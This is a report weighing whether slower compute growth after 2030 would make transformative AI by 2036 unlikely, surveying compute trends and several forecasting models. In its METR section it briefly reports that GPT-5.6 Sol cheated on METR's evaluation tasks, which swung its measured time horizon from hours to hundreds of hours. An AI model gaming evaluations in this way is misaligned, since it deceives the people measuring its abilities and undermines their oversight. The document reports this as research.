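# Whether a slowdown in compute growth after 2030 would make transformative AI by 2036 unlikely

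## The claim, its terms and how fast compute is growing now

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Many forecasts of when it will arrive rely on the growth of computing power, or compute, used to train the leading models, which has increased several-fold a year since about 2010. That growth cannot continue forever, because electricity, chip factories and investors' money are all limited. This leads to the claim that if compute growth stalls after 2030, the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2036 will drop below ten percent on every forecast, and that no other development would lower every forecast that far.

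The claim has four premises:

1. The forecasts count on compute continuing to grow.
2. That growth may stall after 2030.
3. A stall would take each forecast below ten percent.
4. Nothing else would.

Whether a stall in compute growth would be enough to lower the forecasts is a separate question from whether only a stall could do so. A stall could lower every forecast enough to satisfy the claim, even if a worldwide ban on large training runs would do the same. If the stall were too mild to lower them that far, the claim would fail whether or not anything else could. The claim also covers each forecast, so a single well-founded one that stays at fifteen percent would disprove it. The probability of a stall doesn't change the effect a stall would have, but it does determine how far anyone should lower their expectations today.

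### Three terms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP in 2020 and GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 in 2023, a rise of nearly two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). By convention, the count includes only the final run that produces the model and leaves out earlier experiments, which can use more compute than the final run.

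A compute stock is all the AI computing capacity that a company, or the world, has installed at a given time, whereas training compute is the amount of computation used to train one model. The usual unit for a stock is the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Companies use the same stock to train new models, run experiments and answer users' queries (inference).

Effective compute is physical compute times compute efficiency, as the blogger tmychow defines it in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. Better algorithms raise compute efficiency. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and, two years later, trains another with 5×10^26, using algorithms that reach any given result with a quarter of the operations. The second model's effective compute is 2×10^27 FLOP, which is what the first model's algorithms would have needed to match it. Hardware contributed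 a factor of five and algorithms a factor of four, for a twentyfold gain. Effective compute can therefore keep rising through better algorithms even when physical compute does not.

### Slowdown, stall and freeze

People who say compute growth "will slow down" can mean different things. In a slowdown, compute still grows, but at a clearly lower yearly rate. In a stall, spending stops growing, so compute rises only as fast as chips get cheaper and more efficient. In a freeze, training compute stays constant. Here is how each would affect the size of a 10^27 FLOP training run over the six years from the end of 2030 to the end of 2036.

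| | Growth per year | Factor after six years | Size of the run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | 4x | 4,096 | 4.1×10^30 |
| Slowdown | 2x | 64 | 6.4×10^28 |
| Stall | 1.4x | about 7.5 | 7.5×10^27 |
| Freeze | 1x | 1 | 10^27 |

If training compute grows 2x a year instead of 4x, a training run after six years is 64 times smaller than it would have been, but still 64 times larger than the run at the start. In a stall, training runs grow less than tenfold over the same period.

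The 1.4x is a judgement about chips, and the evidence for it is decent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, shows training compute growing 5x a year and training costs growing 3.5x, which implies that compute per dollar grew about 1.4x a year. The same dashboard shows AI chip performance per dollar rising 49 percent a year since 2023, though it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The older rate was nearer 30 percent. If spending stalled, compute could still grow about fivefold in six years at 30 percent a year, or about elevenfold at 49 percent.

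A stall would be milder than the table suggests because chips last for years, so flat spending on new chips keeps adding to the existing stock. If the stock has been growing 2.5x a year, 60 percent of it is less than a year old. If spending then stays flat, chips improve by 1.4x a year and none are retired, the stock grows about 1.8x in the first year and 1.6x in the second, and its growth gradually settles towards 1.4x a year. After six years the stock is about 15 times larger, double the figure in the table. A company that rents its compute on a flat budget doesn't get this extra growth unless rents fall faster than chips improve.

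### How fast compute is growing

Nearly all the public numbers come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, which compiles them from financial filings, satellite images, permits and the companies' own disclosures. The figures are comparable because one group defines the terms, but this also means they are not independent checks on one another.

The familiar estimate that training compute grows 4x to 5x a year dates from May 2024, when Epoch AI fitted trends to its database of models. Training compute for notable models had grown 4.1x a year since 2010, and for the largest language models about 5x a year after mid-2020. For models among the ten largest at their release, it had grown 5.3x a year since 2010 but only about 4.2x after 2018, so growth at the frontier has already slowed once. Epoch tentatively attributes this to early experiments being small for the hardware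 of the day, and to growth becoming harder once a run needed a large dedicated cluster.

The newest estimate is the dashboard's 5x a year since 2020, for which Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x. On that evidence the old trend holds, but the recent data are thin. The largest run with a public estimate is still Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was about 4.3x a year, which is consistent with the trend. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 onwards would have produced a run of several times 10^27 FLOP by the autumn of 2026, and there is no public estimate of one. The reason is probably that companies no longer publish the information needed to make such an estimate, rather than that growth has slowed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes in a footnote that data on closed models are scarce after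 early 2025.

The best models are not always the ones trained with the most compute. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, than for the post-training that follows. Then they found ways to get larger gains from post-training, mainly by training models to reason at length. Because post-training used so little compute, it was cheaper to scale up than pre-training. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have meant more than fifty times. Epoch expected training compute to return to its old trend once post-training had become a large share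 of the total, "though perhaps not for long".

The compute used to train the best models rose slowly for a while, yet capabilities kept improving. This is mild evidence against the premise that progress depends on ever larger training runs. It is weaker evidence against the view that progress depends on compute in general, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as its final training run shrank.

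New chip capacity grows more slowly than training compute. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, the rate was roughly 6x a year. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin, goes on sale. The world's total stock of AI computing power, as opposed to quarterly sales, about tripled in 2025, and cumulative sales reached roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year.

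The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. Epoch AI estimated this rate from only ten record-holders, and varying the data to allow for errors in size and date gave rates from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. The largest data centre is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch expects nothing much bigger before the second half of 2027. Then two sites should bring the record back to trend, including Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A pause of more than a year between records would therefore not be a sign that growth had stalled.

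A large data center won't necessarily be used for a large training run, since its users may prefer many experiments to one enormous model. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could complete more than twenty GPT-4-scale runs every month.

Spending is growing fastest at the companies that build the leading models. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and its computing capacity rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025.

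Hyperscalers, the firms that own most of the data centres, have been raising their capital expenditure by a steadier 70 percent a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it at $156.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. This growth fits the chip data well, since spending that grows 1.7x a year, multiplied by a 1.49x yearly gain in compute per dollar, gives the measured 2.5x growth in new capacity. In a stall, spending would stay flat and the 1.7x would become 1x.

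### Why the rates differ, and for how long they can

Training compute can grow faster than the world's total AI chip capacity because a single run uses so little of it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, put that share at about 2.5 percent of installed capacity in 2025. It projected that training compute would grow 4x to 5x a year and capacity 2.3x. At those rates the share roughly doubles every year, and if runs do not get longer, one run would need every AI chip on Earth between 2030 and 2032. Chip supply would limit training compute well before then, since the same chips also have to serve users and run experiments.

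Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, that growth could slow after 2027 unless developers compensate with more chips.

Companies can similarly expand their compute faster than the world does for a while, by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which two companies start with a combined 20 percent share and quadruple their compute every year while the world triples its own. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world does. Continuing to grow 4x a year would then require more than doubling capital expenditure each year, from a base of perhaps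 $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Arithmetic alone therefore implies some slowdown around the end of the decade, even before considering limits on power and chip production, but it does not imply a stall. If growth in the leading companies' compute slowed to 2.5x a year, the rate at which new capacity now grows, their compute would still multiply about 240 times in six years. But even that pace would require spending to rise 70 percent a year, or 24-fold over the six years, and AI investment is already close to one percent of world output. Such an increase is hard to imagine in an economy like today's. For the near term, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

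Which of these quantities matters depends on the forecast. Forecasters who estimate how much compute transformative AI requires compare that amount with training compute, usually effective training compute. Those who model AI taking over AI research also need a company's compute stock, because both the experiments and the AIs doing the research run on it. Forecasters who extend a trend in what AI can do may have no term for compute, in which case they assume that whatever drove the trend will continue. Hardly any forecasts use the largest data centre. It is more useful as an early warning, since a gigawatt site takes about two years to build and is visible from orbit for most of that time.

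*AI in 2030* projects that the largest AI models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, and it uses that projection to predict which existing benchmarks AI will have solved by then. It does not predict when AI will match a skilled human at every cognitive task, because nobody knows how much more scaling that would take or whether scaling is enough. Anyone using compute growth to forecast when transformative AI will arrive therefore also has to estimate how much compute it requires.

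## Forecasts that estimate how much compute transformative AI needs

One way to forecast transformative AI is to estimate how much computation it would take to build, then work out when someone could afford that much. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried a simple version in 1988, comparing the speed of computers with that of the human brain. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at essentially all cognitive work, by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Later forecasters estimated the compute needed to train such an AI rather than to run it, and gave a range instead of a single estimate.

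Forecasters start with a probability distribution over the requirement, meaning the effective compute that a training run would need. Next they project the effective compute of the largest run in each future year:

effective compute = dollars spent on the run × operations per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution over compute requirements that lies below the effective compute projected for that year. Suppose a forecaster spreads the probability evenly over twelve orders of magnitude, from 10^27 to 10^39 FLOP. Each year then adds about eight percentage points if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but only about four if it grows 3.2x (half an order of magnitude). Slower growth therefore moves probability to later years, and the effect by 2036 depends on how much of the distribution lies just above the largest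 training runs so far.

The relevant models are Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors (2020), Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023), Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE (2025). They differ in how they set the compute requirement and in what they assume limits compute growth.

### How much would be enough

Cotra wrote her report, usually called Bio Anchors, at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so she based her estimates on biology. One of her six anchors is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations in thirty years. Another is all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. A third uses the size of the human genome. The other three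 describe a neural network about as powerful as a brain, trained on tasks that take seconds, weeks or years.

Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90 percent and left 10 percent for the possibility that all of them are much too low, as Epoch AI explains. The middle of her distribution is around 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Critics attacked the anchors, which look arbitrary, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, points out that the highest and lowest ones roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network trained on tasks that take hours to days, barely changes the result.

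The Direct Approach replaces biology with measurements of language models. It uses a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word) from its number of parameters, N, and the amount of training text, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as models and datasets grow, and together they measure how far the model's writing differs from a person's. As they shrink, a judge has to read more text to tell the two apart. Epoch AI used scientific papers as its benchmark, reasoning that AI that could write papers indistinguishable from real ones would probably be transformative. Its 80 percent range for how much text a human judge should need is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. In Epoch's median estimate, a human judge needs about 53 times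 as much text as a mathematically ideal one.

In a rough calculation from the middle of the range, a human judge needs about 21,000 tokens to tell a model's writing from a person's, so an ideal judge needs about 400. If the ideal judge reaches 10-to-1 odds after 400 tokens, each token reveals only about 0.006 nats of information on average. With Epoch's central values for the scaling law, getting that close to human writing takes roughly 10^34 FLOP. Epoch treats such figures as an upper bound, since another method may need less compute than imitating people, and so shrinks the distribution towards 10^25 FLOP. This lowers the estimate in the example to between 10^31 and 10^32 FLOP, more than four orders of magnitude below the middle of Cotra's distribution. Better algorithms between 2020 and 2023 explain only part of that gap.

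The weak point is the inference that a model able to write convincing text can also do the work the text describes. A paper can read like research without containing a discovery, and Epoch fitted the scaling law to internet text rather than scientific papers. Epoch also calls the factor that accounts for slow human judges perhaps the most subjective of its inputs.

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement and examined what would happen before AI reached it. He compared an AI that could readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, with one that could perform all of them. AI at the 20 percent level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, which would attract investment and speed up AI research. Davidson's best guess is that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute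 as 20 percent automation, though he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) turns the same idea into a formula. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), starts with AI able to do 10 percent of tasks and sets full automation at 10^36.5 effective FLOP, a figure taken from Cotra. On the default settings, the automated share begins to rise at about 4×10^30 effective FLOP and then gains roughly 15 percentage points with each order of magnitude. On these settings, companies can also replace up to two and a half orders of magnitude of training compute by letting the AI compute for longer on each task, at a high running cost.

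GATE's default compute requirement is probably too high. Cotra's figure assumes 2020 algorithms, but GATE counts algorithmic gains only from 2025. If algorithms improved about threefold a year between 2020 and 2025, the default is more than two orders of magnitude too high.

Three of the four models thus take their requirement from Cotra, so their agreement is not independent evidence about how much compute is enough.

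### How the models project compute

None of the four models extends today's compute growth of about 5x a year to 2036. The table shows how fast physical compute grows in each model, excluding gains from algorithms.

| Model | Growth at first | What slows it | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 1.9x a year from 2025 | Spending reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, in the early 2040s | About 1.4x a year |
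| Direct Approach | Spending rises 2.5x to 3.5x a year, and chips improve | Spending nears a ceiling, typically around 0.14% of world output, in about 2030 | Chip improvements plus economic growth |
| Davidson, original settings | 1.9x a year | The largest run uses 10% of the world's AI compute, in about 2029 | About 1.25x a year, until AI attracts more investment |
| Davidson, 2025 update | About 4x a year | Limits on finance | 2.5x a year by 2030 |
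| GATE | Chosen inside the model | Fast expansion becomes expensive, and chips approach physical limits | Chosen inside the model |

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, that spending would then double every two years, and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. These assumptions imply a run of 4×10^26 FLOP in 2025, close to Grok 4's 5×10^26. After 2025, they imply that compute grows 1.9x a year, slightly slower than the 2x a year in the slowdown described earlier. Her forecast therefore does not rely on the recent growth of 4x or 5x a year continuing into the 2030s.

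The Direct Approach assumes, as its typical case, something close to the slowdown this report considers. Epoch AI started from a cost of $61 million for the largest run in 2023 and let spending grow until it neared a ceiling. It drew that ceiling from a wide distribution, with an 80 percent range of 0.0137 to 1.46 percent of world output. At the middle of the range, the ceiling is a little under $200 billion for one run, and spending that triples every year gets there in about 2030 or 2031. Spending would reach the lowest ceiling in the range in about 2028 and the highest in about 2033. After that, it grows only as fast as the world economy, around 2 percent a year. Chips continue to improve, with a limit of 250x on the gains from specialised designs, and algorithms improve towards a limit of their own.

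In Davidson's model, the supply of chips limits compute growth. A developer can increase its largest run quickly by using a bigger share of the world's AI chips, but only until that share can rise no further. In a simplified version of the model, the effective compute of the largest run grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (5x) a year at first, and later by 0.4 (2.5x). At the average speed, crossing the four orders of magnitude between 20 percent and full automation takes about eight years. In the full model, which includes more bottlenecks, it takes twelve years if AI does not help with research or raise economic output, and five if it does. If Davidson's estimate of this feedback from automation is about right, the feedback more than makes up for the slowdown in compute growth.

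In his 2025 update of the model, which Astral Codex Ten discusses, John Crox assumed a slowdown for financial reasons. He started from the growth in physical compute that Epoch AI had measured, about 4x a year, and lowered it to 3x by 2027 and 2.5x by 2030. He also slowed algorithmic progress from 3x to 2.25x a year. Crox reasoned that staying on trend would soon require nearly $1 trillion of data centres to train and serve the leading models, and that investors would fund them only if AGI looked very close.

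He also tested how much chip spending matters once AI has become valuable enough to attract heavy investment. Raising the growth in spending from 19 to 40 percent a year shortened the last stretch to full automation by only about four months, because algorithms in the model are improving so fast by then that chips matter less. But the test compares two positive growth rates, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if spending stopped growing before AI became that valuable.

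GATE calculates the level of investment instead of assuming it. An imaginary planner who knows the future divides world output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Spending has no fixed ceiling, but the extra cost of building quickly limits it. On the default settings, adding compute at a yearly rate equal to half the existing stock costs almost four times as much as buying the same chips slowly, and adding it at a rate equal to the whole stock costs ten times as much. The stock also loses 30 percent of its capacity a year as hardware fails or becomes outdated, so the planner must keep investing just to maintain it.

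These costs look much too high compared with recent experience. The world's stock of AI compute about tripled in 2025. GATE's formula implies that such an expansion should have cost nearly twenty times the ordinary price, but compute per dollar kept improving. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, called its assumptions about these costs controversial, though he valued having a formula to debate.

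Even with such severe costs, the planner invests heavily. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, reports that investment in compute may exceed 10 percent of world output, and that the default run immediately puts 20 percent, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Epoch calls that result unrealistic. By comparison, the largest data-centre owners are on course to spend a little over $1 trillion in 2027. The planner invests so much because the model assumes it knows that full automation will come and pay off, which real investors don't know. GATE is therefore a poor guide to how much companies will spend, and we can't use it to settle whether capital will run short after 2030.

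### Dates and probabilities

In 2020, Bio Anchors gave a median date in the early 2050s and a probability of about 17 percent for 2036. This was the chance that someone could afford a large enough training run by then, rather than the chance that anyone would have built transformative AI. Cotra's personal estimate at the time was about 15 percent. In 2022 she raised it to 35 percent and moved her median from 2050 to 2040. The 2020 figures for 2036 are above ten percent even though they are based on a very high compute requirement and slow growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency.

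Less optimistic inputs can make the model's dates much later. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reran Cotra's model with estimates from superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, who had taken part in a tournament on existential risks. They expected the most expensive training run to cost only $35 million in 2025, spending to double every 8.4 years and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years. Together these estimates imply that the compute used in the largest run grows about 1.3x a year, slower than in a stall. The model then gave roughly a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters' own median forecast was 3.75 percent, so most of their scepticism had nothing to do with compute. Their cost estimate for 2025 was also far too low, since Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 had already cost $61 million.

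Cotra's dates look late mainly because algorithms improved faster than she assumed. Astral Codex Ten puts growth in effective compute at 10.7x a year, compared with the 3.6x that Cotra and Davidson expected. Algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year, while they had expected it to rise by about 30 percent. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about three quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth in effective compute. Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one paper about image recognition, and wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The error matters for the claim about a stall because better algorithms could keep raising effective compute after spending on chips levels off.

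Davidson's model gave a median forecast of 2043, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors did with the same distribution of compute requirements. The difference came from higher spending limits, AI that speeds up AI research, and the possibility of using large amounts of compute to run AI. The published summary gives no probability for 2036.

Crox's update combined Epoch's growth figures with a much lower compute requirement, though it is often summarised as moving the date to 2030 through the growth figures alone. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024, trained with about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate around 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. With six orders of magnitude between 1 percent and full automation, this lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2×10^32. On the interactive version of the model, which originally dated full automation to about 2040, the growth figures alone gave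 late 2034, the lower requirement alone gave 2032, and both together gave late 2028.

Unlike the growth figures, which are measurements, the 2.5 percent is a guess. Nobody has measured the share of research tasks that those systems could take over, and Crox found it hard to estimate from data. The 2034 date is therefore the more cautious reading of the update. It comes from one run with central settings and has no stated probability, but it suggests roughly even odds of transformative AI by 2036.

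The date of full automation varies widely across Crox's scenarios. The central one puts it in 2027 or 2028, and the aggressive one puts it by the end of 2026, which will not happen. In the conservative scenario, growth in physical compute falls to 1.5x a year by the early 2030s, algorithms improve only 1.5x a year throughout, and the requirement is 10^35. Full automation still arrives in 2035 or 2036. But compute and ordinary algorithmic progress cover only about five of the eight orders of magnitude needed, and the scenario relies on AI researchers finding the rest in about a year. It shows that full automation by 2036 is possible despite slow compute growth if AI research speeds itself up that much.

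The Direct Approach gives the earliest dates, with a median of 2029. It puts the probability of transformative AI at 57 percent by 2030, 85 percent by 2050 and 91 percent by 2100. Epoch's table has no entry for 2036, but the figure must lie between 57 and 85 percent. The model's ceiling on spending helps explain why it adds only 28 percentage points in the two decades after 2030. Most of the probability comes from the fast growth before spending reaches the ceiling.

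Those figures should be lower now, because some of the time they cover has passed without transformative AI. The model gave a 10 percent chance of it arriving by 2025, and ruling that out leaves about 52 percent by 2030. Epoch had also raised its estimate of the compute required because training runs of around 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. By the same logic, the estimate should rise again now that a run fifty times larger has not produced it either. Epoch last changed the model's main inputs in October 2023. A rerun would probably give less than 52 percent by 2030, though only a very large revision would bring the chance by 2036 below 10 percent. Epoch presents the model as an extrapolation, not as its considered view of when transformative AI will arrive.

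GATE calculates one path for each set of assumptions, not a probability by year, and Epoch AI warns that the model's numbers are much less reliable than its general patterns. Even with conservative assumptions about the returns to research, the world in the model accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, or by about 2045. But the developers assume that enough compute will eventually automate any task, so the model cannot test this assumption.

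The default run is far more aggressive, projecting that the world economy will grow 23 percent in 2027, a figure highlighted in Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a discussion by two economists. Optional settings make the planner uncertain about automation, reduce the returns to research and stop workers from changing jobs. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that with all of these settings on, world output still grows 12 percent a year once AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. The settings change the projected path considerably, but they do not give a probability of transformative AI by 2036.

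The other three models leave out some or all of the time between when a sufficiently capable AI could be trained and when it would affect the economy. Cotra estimated when a training run would become affordable, Davidson ignored delays in deployment, and the Direct Approach assumes transformative AI arrives once there is enough effective compute. The probability of an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's should therefore be somewhat lower than these models give for transformative AI. If the delay is four years, for example, a model's probability for 2032 should be used for 2036. In Cotra's 2020 model, that lowers the chance from about 17 percent to just under 11 percent.

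## Forecasts that extrapolate task length, coding speed and revenue

Nobody can measure how much compute transformative AI needs until someone has built it, so some forecasters start from what they can measure today: the length of tasks AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers and the revenue it earns. They extend each trend until it reaches a level they consider high enough. Choosing that level takes judgement, but the trends come from data about AI rather than about brains or evolution.

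### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times them. It runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time people took:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent. METR also reports the shorter task length at which the chance is 80 percent.

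GPT-5 has a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon measures how long tasks take human experts, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. GPT-5's success rate varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

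METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and estimated that the horizon was doubling every seven months. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, nearly ten doublings above GPT-5's horizon in August 2025. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach a year of work in the spring of 2031. At four months, which is closer to the recent pace, it would do so in late 2028.

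This calculation depends only on the date, but training compute was growing 4x to 5x a year while METR's trend took shape, and AI companies were also hiring quickly. Extending the line to 2036 therefore assumes that these inputs keep growing as before, or that something else makes up for a slowdown. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), slower growth in compute or staff would bend the line down, and AI that speeds up AI research would bend it up. The line could also curve upwards without faster research, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon.

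### What the 2026 measurements can support

METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, adding longer ones and removing some that were flawed. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth on the revised measure at about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a large share of compute.

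The revised task set soon had too few hard tasks to measure newer models well. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least that level in the spring. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis affect the estimates more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated some recent horizon estimates, lowering them by up to 20 percent.

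Cheating caused a bigger problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. According to R&D World, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

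The latest measurement, from 20 November 2026, is in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which reports METR's results for public models on work relevant to AI research. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

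The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the growth rate.

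However, the same proportional increase in the time horizon is harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time above that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the older part of the trend is a poor guide to longer tasks.

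Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times as long as METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, but only a third to half as long on typical tasks inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds a much larger gap for work inside these companies. At 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times longer than those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's.

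If that gap stayed constant, AI would handle tasks of a given length in real work less than two years after doing so in tests, since a factor of 41 is between five and six doublings at four months each. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Redwood sees no rapid growth in its own, smaller gap. Unlike Redwood, Naam estimates METR horizons from other benchmark scores, so some of the larger gap may come from that conversion. A gap that keeps widening would seriously weaken these forecasts, because the trend in tests would then be of little use for predicting when AI can do the work itself.

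### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replaced the plain extrapolation with a model of what drives progress. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model reaches it when effective compute, here training compute times software efficiency, passes a required level. In simplified form, software efficiency improves as follows:

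growth in software efficiency per year = research effort × S^(1−β)

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

S is software efficiency, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. If β is 0.5, a company whose software has become 100 times more efficient needs ten times the research effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. Research taste is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Experiment throughput depends on coding labour, human or AI, and on the compute available for experiments. Each can partly replace the other, but a company with plenty of coding labour and too little compute will still run too few experiments.

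Compute therefore matters for training models, running experiments and running the AI coders. In the forecasting model, each use gets a fixed share of the company's compute. If that compute grew more slowly, so would training runs and the research that makes software more efficient.

The model's forecasts are already based on a slowdown in compute growth after 2030, but not a stall. Growth falls gradually from roughly 2x a year in 2030 to 1.25x a year by 2058. Compute therefore grows about 50-fold between 2030 and 2036, close to the 64-fold growth in the slowdown described at the start of this report and far above the 7.5-fold growth in a stall.

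The December 2025 version shows how much such assumptions can matter. With Eli Lifland's settings, the group's earlier model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027, while the new one predicted December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference came from a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone. Lower projections for compute and human labour together added about one year, so slower compute growth alone probably accounted for less than a year. New estimates of other inputs added about one year, as did including experiment compute.

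The assumed shape of the horizon trend mattered more. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, preferred a curve that steepens as horizons lengthen. Replacing it with a plain exponential delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With the recent four-month doubling time, the plain exponential gave 2030.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates earlier again, mainly because METR's horizons had grown faster. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Nobody knows which horizon is enough, and the group has doubted whether any finite horizon is.

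### Coding speed and revenue

Because of that problem, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds two other ways of setting the requirement. The August version of the model can use time horizon, revenue or coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers). Each author chooses how to weight the methods, and all of them give coding uplift the most weight.

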